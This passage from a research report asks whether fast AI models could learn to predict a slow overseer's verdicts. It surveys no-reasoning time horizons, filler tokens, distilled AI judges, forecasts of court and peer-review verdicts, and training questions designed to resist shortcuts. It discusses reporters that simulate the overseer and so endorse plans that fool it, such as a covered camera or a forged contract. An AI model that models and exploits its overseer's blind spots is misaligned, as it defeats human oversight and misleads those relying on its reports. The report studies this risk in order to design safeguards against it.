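*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's time horizon.

For GPT-5.5, the horizon is about 3 minutes of human time, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. Since 2019, the time horizon has doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days) and the token horizon every 437 days. If the trend continued, models would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Ryan Greenblatt's earlier study of mathematics alone, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), found a similar horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every nine months, although Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times.

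These horizons are rough. The interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Readers of *Think Fast* pointed out that only one benchmark in the main set has questions that take people more than half an hour. Using only questions with measured human times gives a doubling time of 349 days, but with an interval from about six months to more than five years. Some questions also test recall more than reasoning. However, Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, since models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when they must answer at once. They measured what models can do without writing and do not claim that models use this ability to conceal anything.

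Developers have proposed overseers that would take far longer than three minutes. A 40-hour verdict takes 800 times as long. If each of the 111,111 calls in the five-round amplification tree used only 100 tokens of reasoning, the whole tree would use about 11 million tokens, more than 7,000 times GPT-5.5's token horizon. These results give no evidence that a model could carry out such a process within a single answer.

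The gap may also be growing. Ward and colleagues compare their trend with an earlier estimate for models that reason in writing while they carry out software tasks, whose horizon doubled every 182 days. They say the two trends separated after GPT-4, because most later gains came from written reasoning. If both continued, the ratio between the horizons would double about every 355 days, since

1 / (1/182 − 1/373) ≈ 355.

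METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since put the doubling time of the horizon with written reasoning at 131 days for models released after 2023. With that figure, the ratio would double about every 202 days. The comparison mixes different kinds of task, but it supports the idea that an overseer with AI assistants can stay ahead of a reporter that answers at once, because the assistants can use written reasoning and their horizon has been growing faster.

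### A jump with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, broke the slower trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it on 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks and estimated its time horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes.

The estimate is uncertain because the questions were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, so the curve was fitted to few failures and gave a horizon of two and a half hours on the short-answer questions. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with questions that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes instead.

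Even 19 minutes is more than six times GPT-5.5's horizon. That increase took less than half a year, but would have taken about 2.7 years at one doubling every 373 days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a separate competition mathematics test in which the UK AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

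In another test, one researcher avoided that problem by writing new questions that link several facts. For one question, the model had to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time. When the question described Belgrade only as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time. When it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30%, 0% and 0% on the same three versions. A person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes for any of them, so the number of steps can matter more than the time a person takes.

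Astra's results also varied a lot between benchmarks, as this selection shows.

| Benchmark, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |
| Detecting deliberate underperformance | 18% | 73% |
| Detecting sabotage from an agent's actions alone | 56% | 54% |
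| Detecting sabotage from its actions and written reasoning | 99% | 99% |

The last three rows give the share of bad cases a model caught while raising false alarms on 1.5% of the good ones. These tasks are the closest to an overseer's work, and improvement on them was not uniform. Astra was no better than GPT-5.5 at recognising sabotage from actions alone, even though Astra's general horizon was several times as long. A model's general horizon is therefore a poor guide to how well it can make a particular kind of judgment quickly.

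A change of design may explain the jump. Fortune (2026) describes reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", and a reply from OpenAI researchers that the company had limited how far it used the method. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs its internal state through the same layers more than once. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 blocks of layers twice. It does about as much computation as a model with 44 different blocks but stores only half as many.

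Raschka thinks Astra probably uses loops, but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra does far more than GPT-4 in each answer without taking many times as many sequential steps. A speed penalty would rise with every loop, since each one takes as long as the first, but a penalty on the number of parameters would not.

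### From 50% success to matching verdicts

A 50% success rate means little for a yes-or-no verdict, because a coin toss achieves it. *Think Fast* corrects for chance. If guessing succeeds with probability *c*, a raw success rate *p* becomes

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

With two possible answers, *c* is 0.5, so a model has to be right 75% of the time to reach a corrected score of 50%. When one verdict is much more common than the other, *c* must instead be the accuracy of always predicting the common one.

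A shortcut simulator also has to match far more than half of the verdicts. In the earlier comparison of reporters, it disagreed with 3% of the labels. For yes-or-no questions, 97% agreement is a corrected score of 94%. Setting *p*(*t*) to 0.94 and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *h* (0.06/0.94)^(1/*b*).

The curve with the imaginary benchmarks has *h* at 18.7 minutes and *b* at about 0.55, so *t* is about 8 seconds. On this curve, Astra could reach the accuracy the shortcut needs on questions that take people 8 seconds. Its 50% horizon is more than a hundred times as long, but its 80% horizon is only a minute and a half.

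The 8 seconds should not be taken literally, because the curve averages over very different tasks. Astra is nearly perfect on some tasks that take much longer, and it fails many short number puzzles. But the calculation shows how much the horizon shrinks when the required accuracy rises.

Predicting a verdict can be easier or harder than solving the problem, so a model's time horizon for solving problems sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on which verdicts it can predict. Suppose a plan swaps the diamond for a replica that overseers cannot distinguish from the real one. Working out that the plan involves a swap might take an hour, while predicting that overseers will answer "safe" might take a second. Prediction can be harder than solving when an overseer is confused, because the model has to guess which of several mistakes the overseer will make.

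### Extra tokens without extra reasoning

A model can use more computation before it answers, even if it writes no reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a set of 907 mostly easy competition problems and required an immediate answer to each. It solved 45% of them, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each problem in the prompt. Meaningless Latin text of similar length worked equally well, and so did stating the problem five times.

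The improvement came from the extra tokens, not the wording of the prompt. Opus 4.5 solved 45.8% of the problems when the prompt described filler but included none, and 50.4% with unexplained filler.

Filler helps because the model's layers process every token in the prompt, so extra tokens give the model more places to store and combine partial results. The number of layers between the question and the answer stays the same, so the model can do more work in parallel but cannot carry out a longer sequence of steps. Opus 4.5 solved about 91% of the problems with written reasoning. Answering at once lowered that by 45 percentage points, of which filler recovered roughly 6. Greenblatt estimates that repeating the problem multiplies the time horizon of the models that benefit by about 1.3.

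Older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing measurable from filler. Too much filler can also lower scores. Counting to 100 cut Gemini 3 Pro's score on generated arithmetic problems from 53% to 32%. In mathematics, GPT-6 Astra gained more from filler than Opus 4.5 did. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that 500 filler numbers raised Astra's 77% score on competition problems by about 12 percentage points. But shorter filler lowered its score by 10 to 14 points on a test of numerical reasoning about scheming.

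Filler tokens make it important whether a speed penalty counts depth or total operations. Three hundred extra tokens add many operations but hardly any depth, because each layer can process them all at the same time. A simulator penalized for depth could therefore use them with almost no added penalty, much as it could simulate one row of an amplification tree.

### Whether a model can foresee its own conclusion

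If a model used long reasoning only to write out a conclusion it had already reached, a fast model might be able to read off that conclusion before the reasoning began. To look for such early conclusions, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained small networks, called probes, to predict the final answer from a model's internal state at each point in its written reasoning. They tested the open model Qwen3-32B and a smaller model on 12 kinds of task, having trained the smaller one on those tasks to reason more briefly and decisively.

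In one task, models had to determine whether a digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. The smaller model counted the digits one by one. Just after the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 51%, about chance. After the last digit, this rose to 97%. Changing one digit can reverse the answer, so it could not be determined early. Without written reasoning, the models did little better than chance on this task.

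A person can count digits in a minute or so, and a short program can do it almost instantly. A language model's quick answer fails because the task needs many small steps and every one of them affects the result. A verdict is hard to predict early when late steps can still change it, and this is only loosely related to the total amount of work.

On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probes found information about the answer near the start. Xu and colleagues describe this information as a rough impression based on familiar patterns rather than a completed plan. On almost all the tasks, the early signal was less accurate than the model's answers without written reasoning, and answers with written reasoning were usually more accurate still.

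A rough impression can still save work. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B skip its written reasoning whenever the early signal indicated very high confidence. It skipped 16.2% of the common-sense questions and 12.4% of the general-knowledge questions, but none of the digit-counting ones. Average accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points, but the model skipped an average of just 2.8% across all the tasks, so it saved little work. Looser settings skipped more and lost more accuracy. A semi-amortized simulator could likewise guess the easy verdicts and deliberate about the rest.

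### Training written reasoning into the weights

Models can learn from worked solutions to answer with fewer written steps than before. This is amortization applied to a model's own reasoning.

Work in 2022 showed that language models solve complex problems better when they write out intermediate steps. By 2024, researchers were trying to get the same benefit without the written steps. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this work, uses the term "implicit reasoning" for multi-step reasoning that a model does without writing out the steps. It can be faster than written reasoning because the model does not have to put each intermediate result into words before continuing.

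*Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) explains a common training method that gradually replaces a model's written reasoning steps with latent tokens, which are lists of numbers that need not correspond to any word. For example, if the first step of a solution takes four tokens to write, training replaces those four with one latent token. The model then has to write the remaining steps correctly using only the question and the latent token, so it learns to put the result of the missing step into the latent token.

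One difficulty is ensuring that each latent token holds the right information. *SIM-CoT* (2025) discusses an earlier method, CODI, which trains the hidden reasoning to match the written reasoning as a whole. This narrows the performance gap between hidden and written reasoning but gives the model only coarse guidance about individual steps.

Another approach scales down the effect of training afterwards. *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) trained a model on artificial examples of reasoning about long documents, then added only part of the change in weights to the original model. The model reasoned visibly with half of the change but wrote hardly any reasoning with a quarter. The half-strength version produced 12.4 times as many tokens. The researchers argue that the quarter-strength model had internalised either the reasoning or some computation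 learned from it. The second possibility matters for overseers because a computation learned from reasoning may reach the same answer by a shortcut.

The step-by-step method needs the written steps as training data. A reporter trained only on an overseer's verdicts doesn't have those steps and must learn a shortcut from the final answers. Developers who also train it on the overseer's notes might therefore unintentionally make the overseer easier to simulate.

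### Fast models of slow AI judges

Developers already train fast models to imitate slow AI judges, because they need millions of judgments during training. *VeriFine* (2026) does this for models that reason about driving. A large model that can process images, the teacher, scores each answer on several points of a rubric. A smaller student model receives the same scene, instruction and answer, and learns to predict all the scores in a single forward pass. With *n* scores for each of *B* examples, training minimises

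−(1/*nB*) Σ [ *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) ],

where *y* is the teacher's score, *p* is the student's prediction, and the sum covers every score of every example. As with any amortized prediction, the teacher's reasoning does not appear in the formula.

The student ran about 300 times as fast as the teacher, fast enough to supply rewards while another model trained. These rewards are predictions of the teacher's scores, so the model being trained can gain from any plan that the student scores higher than the teacher would.

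Other developers build a single judge with a fast mode and a slow mode. *FairJudge* (2026) reports that its fast mode took about a twelfth or a thirteenth of the time with "only marginal performance degradation". The table shows results by subject for the 8-billion-parameter version of *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) on JudgeBench, where the judge has to identify the better of two answers. The last column is the fast mode's margin over the 50% expected from guessing, divided by the slow mode's margin.

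| Subject | Fast mode | Slow mode | Share of the slow mode's margin over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 62.6% | 61.9% | 106% |
| Mathematics | 78.4% | 82.1% | 88% |
| Coding | 67.9% | 81.0% | 58% |
| Reasoning | 58.6% | 77.6% | 31% |
| Overall | 65.1% | 72.4% | 67% |

The fast mode scores only 7 points lower overall, but on reasoning questions it loses more than two-thirds of the slow mode's advantage over guessing. On knowledge questions, slow thinking adds nothing. A smaller version with 4 billion parameters loses less on reasoning, scoring 66.8% in fast mode and 77.0% in slow mode, so the size of the loss depends on the model as well as the subject. Developers who want an overseer's deliberation to be hard to replace would gain little by asking it mainly about facts.

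These percentages measure accuracy, and they do not reveal how often the two modes gave the same verdict. If one judge is right with probability *a* and another with probability *b* on questions with two possible answers, their rate of agreement can be anything from

|*a* + *b* − 1| to 1 − |*a* − *b*|.

With *a* at 65.1% and *b* at 72.4%, agreement could be as low as 37.5% or as high as 92.7%. If their mistakes were independent, it would be about 57%. A fast judge could be nearly as accurate as a slow one and still predict the slow one's verdicts badly if the two make mistakes on different questions.

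The slow judges here were also single models, so the results don't show how well a fast model would predict the outcome of a debate or an amplification tree. A useful test would look separately at the questions the slow judge gets wrong, about 28% of the total in this case. A fast judge that repeated most of those mistakes would have learned to predict the slow judge, while one that answered correctly would be solving the problems itself.

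## How well models forecast slow human judgments

Results for AI judges may not carry over to human overseers. An AI judge can produce millions of verdicts for a fast model to learn from, while people produce far fewer and often disagree even when they have the same evidence. The most direct test with people dates from 2018, before today's language models.

### Fermi estimates and fact-checks

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) gave volunteers two kinds of question. For Fermi questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, volunteers made rough calculations from general knowledge without looking anything up. For fact-checks, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. They gave each answer as a probability, which they could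 revise as more time passed.

| | Fermi estimates | Fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fast judgment | First 15 seconds | First 30 seconds |
| Medium judgment | Up to 60 seconds more | Up to 90 seconds more |
| Slow judgment | Up to 180 seconds more | Up to 360 seconds more |
| Judgments collected | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |

The project was also a small test of distillation. Ought, which ran the project with Evans and other researchers at Oxford, points out that while an amplification process is still weak, training a fast model on its outputs is much the same task as predicting slow human judgments.

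The researchers trained several models on part of the data and scored their predictions of the remaining slow judgments by mean squared error. For example, if a person said 70% and the model predicted 50%, the squared error was 0.2², or 0.04.

| Prediction | Error on fact-checks | Error on Fermi estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best trained model | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| People's average judgment, given the true answer | 0.112 | 0.111 |
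| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |

Predicting the truth with full confidence did much worse than guessing, because people were seldom sure. If *p* is the probability that a person gives to the right answer, the average error of predicting the truth exceeds that of always guessing 50% by

E[(1 − *p*)²] − E[(*p* − ½)²] = ¾ − E[*p*].

The errors in the table imply that people gave the right answer an average probability of about 64.5% on fact-checks and 67% on Fermi estimates. An honest reporter that stated plain facts would match these labels badly. It would do better if it also learned how much people usually doubt a true statement, but even that removed only about a fifth of the error from guessing 50%, so most of the variation in people's answers had some other cause.

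On fact-checks, the true answer still predicted people's judgments better than any trained model did, but on Fermi estimates the best model predicted them better than the true answer. That model pooled other people's answers to the same question and ignored both the question's wording and who was answering. This works only for questions that somebody has already judged, so it wouldn't help a simulator predict verdicts on new plans.

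Quick judgments were a fair substitute for slow ones. When the researchers hid 97% of the slow judgments in the training data, the lowest error rose from 0.123 to 0.127 on fact-checks and from 0.098 to 0.112 on Fermi estimates. A developer who can collect only a few slow labels might therefore train a usable predictor mostly on fast ones. A reporter learning to simulate the overseer might also be trained this way.

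But this result depends on fast and slow judgments that were too similar, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. Extra time made people more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They also struggled to separate differences in skill from luck, and could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally good. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, so the language models of the time overfitted when the researchers trained them on the wording. Evans and colleagues concluded that the dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, so the prediction errors reflect the methods and data of 2018 more than how predictable people are.

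### Forecasting the Supreme Court

Courts are a better source of slow verdicts, because judges hear arguments, often deliberate for months, and publish the result. In most US Supreme Court cases, the justices vote to affirm or reverse a lower court's decision.

*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) recounts a contest to predict the outcomes of cases in the Supreme Court's 2002 term. A statistical model that used six facts about each case, including the lower court it came from and the type of party on each side, predicted more outcomes correctly than 83 law professors and appellate lawyers. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) objected that an earlier model worked only for one fixed group of justices, and built one that covered almost two centuries.

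Stiglitz then fine-tuned an open language model with 70 billion parameters on the terms from 2010 to 2023. The model predicted each justice's vote in the 2024 term using material from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript.

| Forecaster | Terms forecast | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-fact model | 2002 | 67% | 75% |
| Individual legal experts | 2002 | 68% | 59% |
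| Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's model | 1816–2015 | 72% | 70% |
| The same method, retrained | 2024 | 68% | 75% |
| Always predicting "reverse" | 2024 | 65% | 73% |
| Online crowd of human forecasters | 2024 | 81% | 76% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 2024 | 74% | 82% |

A forecaster who has read nothing can get nearly three-quarters of the cases right by always predicting "reverse", because the justices mostly choose cases they suspect the lower court got wrong. That baseline puts in perspective the other figures and Justice Sotomayor's remark, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*, that successful AI forecasts show "we're way too predictable".

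Of the 56 cases in the test term, the language model predicted 46 correctly and the rule 41. The model gained its five-case lead by identifying 7 of the 15 cases in which the Court affirmed, while wrongly predicting that it would affirm in 2 others. The model predicted only one of the six unanimous decisions to affirm, and Stiglitz suspects that it predicts the usual outcome when it has little else to base a prediction on.

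Its probabilities were more informative than this comparison suggests. Their mean squared error on individual votes was 0.17, compared with about 0.23 (0.65 × 0.35) for a forecaster who gave every vote a 65% chance of being "reverse". But some of the improvement might be hindsight. Stiglitz used other language models to extract the legal stakes from the briefs, and if any of them were trained on text about the 2024 rulings, that could have affected what they extracted.

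### Base rates, the case and the judge

A forecaster can predict a judge's verdict by knowing how often each verdict occurs (the base rate), by understanding the case, or by modeling the particular judge. Only a model of the judge would let a reporter reproduce that judge's characteristic mistakes. An honest reporter also understands the case, and using a base rate requires almost no computation.

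Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested how well a language model can predict an individual judge, apart from the facts of the case. They used 110 Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent that gave opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question. The model had to predict the answer of a justice on one side or the other. A model given only the facts and the question must give the same answer for both justices, so it is right exactly half the time.

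These uninformed answers matched the Court's ruling in 91% of cases on average, although always choosing the more common answer would have matched only 57%. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mainly to recall of the rulings. A high score on past cases can therefore come from memory, which won't help predict a verdict that nobody has reached yet.

The researchers next gave each model an anonymous profile of the justice, based on the justice's earlier opinions and covering 14 questions of legal philosophy, such as whether a law's validity depends on its morality. Average accuracy across ten models rose from 50% to 61.7%, and the best model reached 71.2%. Accuracy fell from 91% to 83% for justices who wrote the majority opinion and rose from 9% to 41% for dissenters, so the models still predicted the majority's answer for dissenters more than half the time.

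A well-informed model could guess which justice a profile describes, and Zheng and colleagues mention the possibility that this explains part of the gain. Political outlook doesn't explain all of the gain, because profiles without the question closest to political ideology still improved accuracy by about 10 points.

Some forecasts model only the judges. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an algorithm by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo that ignored the contents of cases. Given the other eight justices' votes in a case and every justice's votes in earlier cases, it predicted the ninth justice's vote correctly 83% of the time. An overseer simulator would not have the other panel members' votes unless it could predict them first.

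Models of judges can also be too crude. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models on the 2025 term and found that much of their accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court settled on narrow technical grounds. Stiglitz's model made a similar mistake in *Thompson v. United States*, where it predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would uphold a conviction for false statements. They voted to reverse, perhaps because the statute's wording covered false statements but not misleading ones. The model seems to have learned more about how they view defendants than about how they read legal texts.

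For some kinds of verdict, a few hundred examples may be enough to learn an individual's habits. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate, where the law leaves judges wide discretion. He trained some models on the rulings of one judge each and another on the rulings of many judges. The single-judge models had F1 scores of up to 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model. (An F1 score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds.) The general model had 20 to 100 times as much training data, so each single-judge model learned from fewer than a thousand rulings.

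The children went to live with their mothers in 67% of rulings, so base rates account for some of this success. The models also worked from facts that another language model had extracted from the published rulings. Judges write their rulings after deciding, and may describe the facts in a way that supports the outcome. Even so, the single-judge models did not transfer well to other judges, which suggests that they had learned something specific to each judge. These results weaken the hope that a shortage of labels will prevent models from simulating a human overseer, at least where the overseer has stable habits and the questions are similar.

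### Peer reviewers and experimental subjects

Peer review is another slow judgment that language models can imitate in seconds. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared models with the reviewers of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. For each paper, the researchers set one human reviewer aside and measured how close that reviewer's score came to the average of the others, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Human reviewers averaged 0.835, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.882, and two other models scored lower than the human reviewers.

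A model can beat people on this measure without understanding papers better. Suppose four reviewers give a paper 4, 8, 4 and 8 out of 10. Each reviewer's score is about 2.7 points from the average of the other three, while a model that gives every paper a 6 is about 0.7 points from each of those averages. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that models use a narrower part of the rating scale than people do, and advises against treating their scores as interchangeable with human ones.

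Cautious scores are less likely to do well on other measures. *PRAIB* (2026) used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha among human reviewers was only 0.34 for ICLR and 0.24 for NeurIPS, another large conference. With GPT-5, the figures were 0.36 and 0.26. A model can therefore agree with reviewers about as well as they agree with one another, though their own agreement is low.

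Reviewers' scores don't determine whether a paper is accepted, either. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude's scores ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. All three models also forecast acceptance better than a constant probability did. These predictions are useful evidence about the final verdict, but they fall far short of the shortcut simulator's near-perfect agreement in this report's earlier comparison of reporters.

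Language models do best at predicting averages over many people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) summarises a 2024 test in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was about 0.85 to 0.94. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4 has been more reliable than human experts in many such experiments, but has blind spots in field experiments that involve gender, ethnicity or social norms. Averaging cancels out most of what is peculiar to each participant, so a model can predict an experiment's average effect well without being able to predict any one person's answer.

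More capable models may be worse at imitating people unless they are trained to do it. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites work in which models with stronger reasoning produced results closer to the theoretical optimum than to what people actually did. Training such a model on an overseer's labels would shift its predictions towards the overseer's answers wherever those differ predictably from the correct ones.

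### Formulas that outperform the expert they copy

Long before language models, psychologists found that a simple model of an expert could be more accurate than the expert. In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that predicted their judgments from a weighted sum of the scores. The psychologists' judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas' predictions.

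The formulas were fitted only to the psychologists' judgments, so they contained no information about diagnosis that was missing from those judgments. Their advantage was consistency, because a formula always gives identical profiles the same answer, while a tired or distracted psychologist may not. Fitting the formula averages out the psychologist's random mistakes but keeps the systematic ones.

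Robyn Dawes extended this work in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Formulas with random weights did about as well as those fitted to the psychologists' judgments, provided each score counted in the right direction. Equal weights did slightly better. Much of the success therefore came from adding up relevant scores, and little from capturing how a particular expert weighed them.

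This means that a shortcut can become more truthful by departing from the overseer's verdicts, provided the overseer's mistakes are random. But a small improvement over the expert doesn't show that a model is honest, because the same formula will repeat every mistake the expert makes consistently.

### The limit set by a judge's inconsistency

If a judge would answer the same question differently on different days, no forecaster who sees only the question can always be right. Let *m* be the probability of the judge's more likely answer to a yes-or-no question. The best possible forecast is that answer, which is correct with probability *m*. If the judge considered the question twice, independently, the two answers would match with probability

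*m*² + (1 − *m*)².

With *m* at 0.9 for every question, the judge agrees with themselves 82% of the time, and no forecaster can exceed 90% accuracy. But suppose the judge is completely consistent on 64% of questions and might as well toss a coin on the rest. Self-agreement is again 82%, yet the best forecaster is now right only 82% of the time. In general, if average self-agreement is *r*, the limit lies somewhere between

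*r* and ½(1 + √(2*r* − 1)).

Agreement between different people does not measure this limit. Zheng and colleagues' three legally trained annotators chose the same label for 69% of the items they compared, but some of their disagreement may reflect settled personal views that a model could learn. Measuring *r* requires the same person to judge the same case twice without remembering the first judgment. Zambrano reports that even getting different judges to rule on the same file has proved impractical, because judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent.

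Human forecasters give a rough lower bound on how accurately the justices' votes can be predicted. An online crowd predicted 81% of the votes correctly in the 2024 term, so the language model's 74% was probably below the highest achievable accuracy. However, the crowd could also use later news and wait until just before each ruling to make its predictions.

Spending more on an overseer can raise the limit on forecast accuracy. A majority vote among nine people removes most of the effect of their independent lapses. If each person gives the more likely answer 90% of the time, the best possible forecast is right 90% of the time for one person and 99.9% of the time for the panel, even though the panel does nine times as much work.

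Supreme Court decisions provide some evidence that complex cases are not necessarily harder to forecast. Observers often regard the cases that the Court leaves until June as the most complex of the term. Stiglitz's model predicted 90% of them correctly, a higher rate than for cases decided earlier. He attributes this to the justices dividing along familiar ideological lines. The sample is small, however, and the Court hears some of these cases late in the term, so a June decision does not always indicate complexity.

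Oral argument improved the model's predictions a great deal for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor, but hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. A justice's questions in court can reveal part of the deliberation before the vote. As with the fast judgments in the 2018 experiment, seeing the start of the judge's thinking helps a forecaster. A reporter that must answer before the overseer has looked at the question can't use such clues.

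### Cases built to mislead the judge

Good forecasts of ordinary rulings, papers and experiments are weak evidence that a model would be accurate on plans selected using its forecasts. Lawyers try to persuade the justices, but nobody searches millions of possible cases for the few that the justices would get wrong. A system that chooses plans by their predicted verdicts may do something close to that. Even within peer review, *Style over Substance?* cautions that a model can agree closely with human scores and still have systematic biases about the language authors write in.

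Evans and colleagues warned in 2018 that systems that predict most slow judgments reasonably well may make large errors on inputs chosen to fool them. But an input that fools the judge need not make the forecast wrong. If a litigant forges a contract well enough that the judge accepts it, a forecaster with the same file will predict an ordinary verdict and be right. Similarly, an overseer simulator predicts the verdict correctly when a photograph covers the lens of the vault's camera.

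Ordinary test cases would rarely distinguish a model that predicts the judge's verdicts from one that identifies whether contracts are genuine. If the judge accepts 3 forgeries in every 1,000 contracts and is right about all the others, their answers would match 99.7% of the time. A random test of 56 cases, as many as in the Court's 2024 term, would have an 85% chance of containing none of these forgeries.

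## Whether training questions can be made to resist shortcuts

An overseer that needs a lot of computation could still protect honesty if enough training questions had verdicts that no shortcut could predict. Ordinary questions rarely distinguish a reporter that predicts the overseer from one that tells the truth, so developers would have to write questions that do. Each must meet the three conditions described earlier: the overseer's label is correct, an honest reporter can quickly find the answer in the predictor's state, and no other quick computation predicts the verdict much better than guessing. Having the overseer do more work helps directly with only the first condition.

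### Encrypted messages and repeated hashing

Suppose someone writes down which drawer holds the diamond, encrypts the note, and shows the encrypted text to the vault's camera. The writer can supply a correct label, but nobody without the key can do better than guess. Christiano and colleagues point out that even an identical copy of the writer would need exponentially long to recover the text. But the predictor lacks the key too, so the honest reporter also has to guess. If the key appears on camera, both the honest reporter and one taking a shortcut can decrypt the note with very little computation. A useful question needs a calculation that the predictor has enough compute to do once but a reporter doesn't have enough compute to repeat.

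Repeated hashing comes closer. A hash function scrambles any input into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to run a good one backwards. Suppose the vault's lock takes a number from a screen and applies a hash function a billion times, using each output as the next input. At a microsecond per step, this takes about 17 minutes. Extra processors don't help, because each step depends on the result of the one before. The doubling trick used to locate a visitor among 64 rooms doesn't work either, because its table would need 2²⁵⁶ rows.

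The honest reporter has an advantage only if the predictor has already calculated the result. The predictor doesn't need to calculate a result that has no effect on the video, and a simulator can read a result that the video displays. Suppose instead that the camera shows the final output, and the question asks for the first digit of the output just before it. The predictor has to calculate that earlier output to predict the video, so the honest reporter can look it up. A simulator that has only the starting number and the video must repeat almost all the steps or run the hash function backwards.

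This question can meet all three conditions if the predictor can carry out a billion steps in sequence. But a reporter could learn to match every label by looking up hash outputs in the predictor's state while still judging diamonds by appearances. The resistant questions therefore have to be about thefts if they are to teach the reporter to be honest about thefts.

No one has proved that the depth of computation needed to apply a function repeatedly must grow in proportion to the number of repetitions. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) describes this as plausible but still an open conjecture.

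### Labels from the person who hid the fact

In the earlier example of a camera with a hundred software flaws, a question about theft comes closer to meeting all three conditions. The operator who exploits a flaw also supplies the label, so a reporter that imitates someone watching the video often answers incorrectly.

Christiano and colleagues answer this with a simulator that does the best inference it can in the human's model of the world, instead of copying the watcher's limited search. The operator's idea came from that model, so a thorough search of the model can find it. They argue that this simulator would go wrong only where the predictor missed the trick, and the honest reporter would go wrong there too. The honest reporter would then be no more accurate than the simulator on any training question.

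The honest reporter may still need less computation. If checking for one flaw takes one unit, checking for all hundred takes 100 units, compared with 20 for the honest reporter in the earlier table. But if operators, out of habit, choose the same five flaws for 60% of their plans, a simulator can catch 60% of the tricks using 5 units. Developers could prevent this by assigning each operator a flaw at random, although they would then need a list of flaws.

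AI assistants could teach the operator about flaws that nobody would otherwise think of, and the simulator would then need to search a larger model of the world. But some knowledge may take less computation to acquire by training a network than by any process that produces explanations for people. Christiano and colleagues compare a model that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second model might take far more computation to train. In that case, the predictor would still contain knowledge that the operator and the assistants lacked.

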